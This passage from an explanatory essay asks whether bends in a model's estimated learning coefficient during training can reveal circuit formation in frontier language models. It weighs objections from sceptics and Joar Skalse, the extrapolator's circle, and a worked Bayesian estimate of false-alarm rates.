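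The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a team may be able to test for an ability it had not thought to test, as with the multigram circuit in the small language model. The sceptic's objection is therefore stronger against treating a bend in the curve as a finding than against using it as a hint about where to test.

The sceptic also objected that many transitions probably overlap throughout the interesting part of a large model's training. By their rough estimate, each known transition takes more than 5 per cent of training on a logarithmic scale. If a model acquires 1,000 abilities at times spread evenly over that scale, and each takes 5 per cent of it, about 50 are under way at any moment. The sum of so many S-shaped curves is smooth, which would fit the smooth curves of the larger Pythia models.

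If that is right, a visible bend in a frontier curve is more likely to come from something that affects the whole model at once, such as a new learning rate, a new data mix or a shift in the router's load. A single circuit would have to be very large to produce one.

Murfet accepted that there might be too many transitions and pointed to restricted estimates as the answer. If each part of the model and each kind of text has its own curve, changes that overlap in the total curve can be seen separately. This worked in the small language model, where the attention heads could be grouped by function using their curves.

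The evidence at the billion-parameter scale is less encouraging. Ji and colleagues tracked how steeply the loss rises around each component's weights. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's steepness correlated with changes in how much the model depended on that component, with a median of 0.51. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they used the model's dependence on a typical component instead. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend shared across the whole model, although some of it was specific to the component in 82 per cent of cases.

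They also found that, on average, the component's own weights accounted for 21 per cent of the changes in steepness, weights in later parts of the network for 44 per cent and weights in earlier parts for 35 per cent. Freezing the other weights during sampling doesn't remove their influence, because they still change from one checkpoint to the next. A bend in one head's curve may therefore come from changes in another layer.

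The agreement also depended heavily on the kind of text. On artificial strings of brackets, the ranking of the final model's components by estimated λ had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of disabling them. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. The researchers had traced the circuit only on the artificial strings, so the model may use other components on natural text. A frontier laboratory cares mainly about natural text and has traced far fewer circuits in it.

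### The same function in two architectures

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher and a critic of the theory, argued from a model that fits polynomials with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

If the only data point is (1, 1), then f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit. Most people would call the constant simpler. Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lower λ, because the parameters of its unused terms can vary more freely. If so, the theory would favour the less plausible solution only because of how the model is written.

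Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which solution had the lower λ, but he accepted that models with this property exist. If there are enough data to fix all five coefficients, λ is 5/2 for both functions, because each coefficient contributes 1/2. The multiplicity m differs, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the theory favours x⁴ through the logarithmic factor.

A smaller pair of models illustrates Skalse's point with λ itself. The two models can express the same functions, because every real number has exactly one real cube root.

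| Model | λ at f(x) = 1 | λ at f(x) = x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = a + b³x⁴ | 2/3 | 1 |
| f(x) = a³ + bx⁴ | 1 | 2/3 |

In the first model, the constant function requires a = 1 and b = 0. Near that point the loss behaves like (a − 1)² + b⁶, and the two terms contribute 1/2 and 1/6 to λ. For x⁴, b must be 1, where b³ has a nonzero slope, so both terms contribute 1/2. The second model reverses the roles. λ can differ between the models because cubing a parameter does not have a smooth inverse: the cube root has no finite slope at zero.

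This matters for a laboratory that wants to calibrate its curve on another model. Suppose an induction circuit raises λ̂ by 5 in a Pythia model. A frontier model with different normalisation layers, a different form of attention or a router may represent the same computation with a different λ. If so, the Pythia result can't be used to interpret a rise of 5 in the frontier model. Comparing the heights of two companies' curves would be just as unsafe.

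Proponents answered that the polynomial is unusual because its freedoms are built into the formula, while in neural networks simpler functions tend to leave more freedom. Skalse agreed that the example is artificial and thought that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. But he objected that the theory doesn't establish this, so one has to assume it or show it separately. The objection largely doesn't affect comparisons within a single run, since the architecture stays the same between checkpoints.

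### The extrapolator's circle

Using small networks to infer what a bend in a frontier model's curve means runs into what the philosopher of science Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. A toxicologist can apply a result from rats to people only if both process the chemical in a similar way, but someone who already knew how people process it would hardly need the rats. Likewise, the team has to know that the small networks and the frontier model are alike in the relevant respects, and if it knew that much about the frontier model, it could probably explain the bend without the small networks.

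Murfet answers that experiments confirming a fundamental theory support many more conclusions than experiments without one, and that the work on small networks should be judged by how well it tests the theory. People usually avoid this circularity in physics the same way. An engineer can trust the laws of mechanics for a bridge that nobody has built before.

Checks in small networks justify reading the learning coefficient in a frontier model only if the theory applies there too. The coefficient has a proven role in Bayesian learning, but frontier models learn by gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, calls it "a central open question" whether the theory's geometry predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. Elliott and colleagues leave the same question open for reinforcement learning. Until someone settles it, the theory can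 suggest what to look for in a frontier model, but it can't justify an engineer's confidence in the reading.

Steel's alternative is to compare the model and its target only at the steps where they are most likely to differ. This doesn't require full knowledge of the target, and a laboratory could do some of it.

1. Check whether the sampler's copies still make roughly the same predictions as the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues did this with fixed limits on how far the predictions, the loss and the accuracy could move.
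2. Date the induction heads without λ̂, as in the test proposed for Pythia, and see whether their restricted curves bend at that time.
3. Implant a small circuit in a copy of the model partway through training, and see whether an analyst can find it.

If the curves fail these checks, the team can stop. If they pass, the argument is no longer circular for abilities like induction, which are compact and exact and which people already know how to find. But if the behaviours that matter most for safety are as diffuse as the sceptic expected, then for those behaviours the team would again be relying on a resemblance it can't check.

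### How much a bend is worth

Bayes' theorem shows how much the missing information matters. In an invented example, a training run has 200 stretches, and a circuit of the kind the laboratory worries about forms in 20 of them, so the prior probability for any one stretch is 10 per cent. The curve bends in 80 per cent of the stretches where such a circuit forms. The probability that a bend indicates such a circuit then depends on how often the curve bends in the other 180 stretches.

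| False-alarm rate | Bends with such a circuit | Bends without one | Probability of a circuit, given a bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16 | 72 | 18% |
| 5% | 16 | 9 | 64% |

With a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent, the bend at checkpoint 120 raises the probability from 10 to 18 per cent. A perfect hit rate would raise it only to 22 per cent. Published work has concentrated on hits, but reducing false alarms would raise the probability far more. Nobody has measured a false-alarm rate for language models, or even for the toy model of superposition. Everything else that can bend a frontier curve, including the 50 or so other abilities forming at the same time, increases the rate.

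A smooth curve isn't very reassuring either. In the first case, it lowers the probability that the circuit is present from 10 to about 4 per cent. For an ability that matters for only one token in a thousand, the curve would bend about equally often with and without the circuit, so a smooth curve would leave the probability at 10 per cent.

The same arithmetic can quantify the sceptic's objection. Suppose the team has a direct test for the ability that also catches 80 per cent of cases but has only 5 per cent false alarms, and that its errors are independent of the curve's. A positive test alone raises the probability from 10 to 64 per cent, and a positive test after a bend raises it to 78 per cent, so the curve adds 14 percentage points. The curve could also save work, since the team would need to test only the 88 stretches with a bend, but the team would then miss four of the 20 circuits.

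Both benefits require a test for the right ability. If the bend comes from something nobody has thought to test, the team has only the curve, and the probability it should report to the head of safety depends on a false-alarm rate the team doesn't know.
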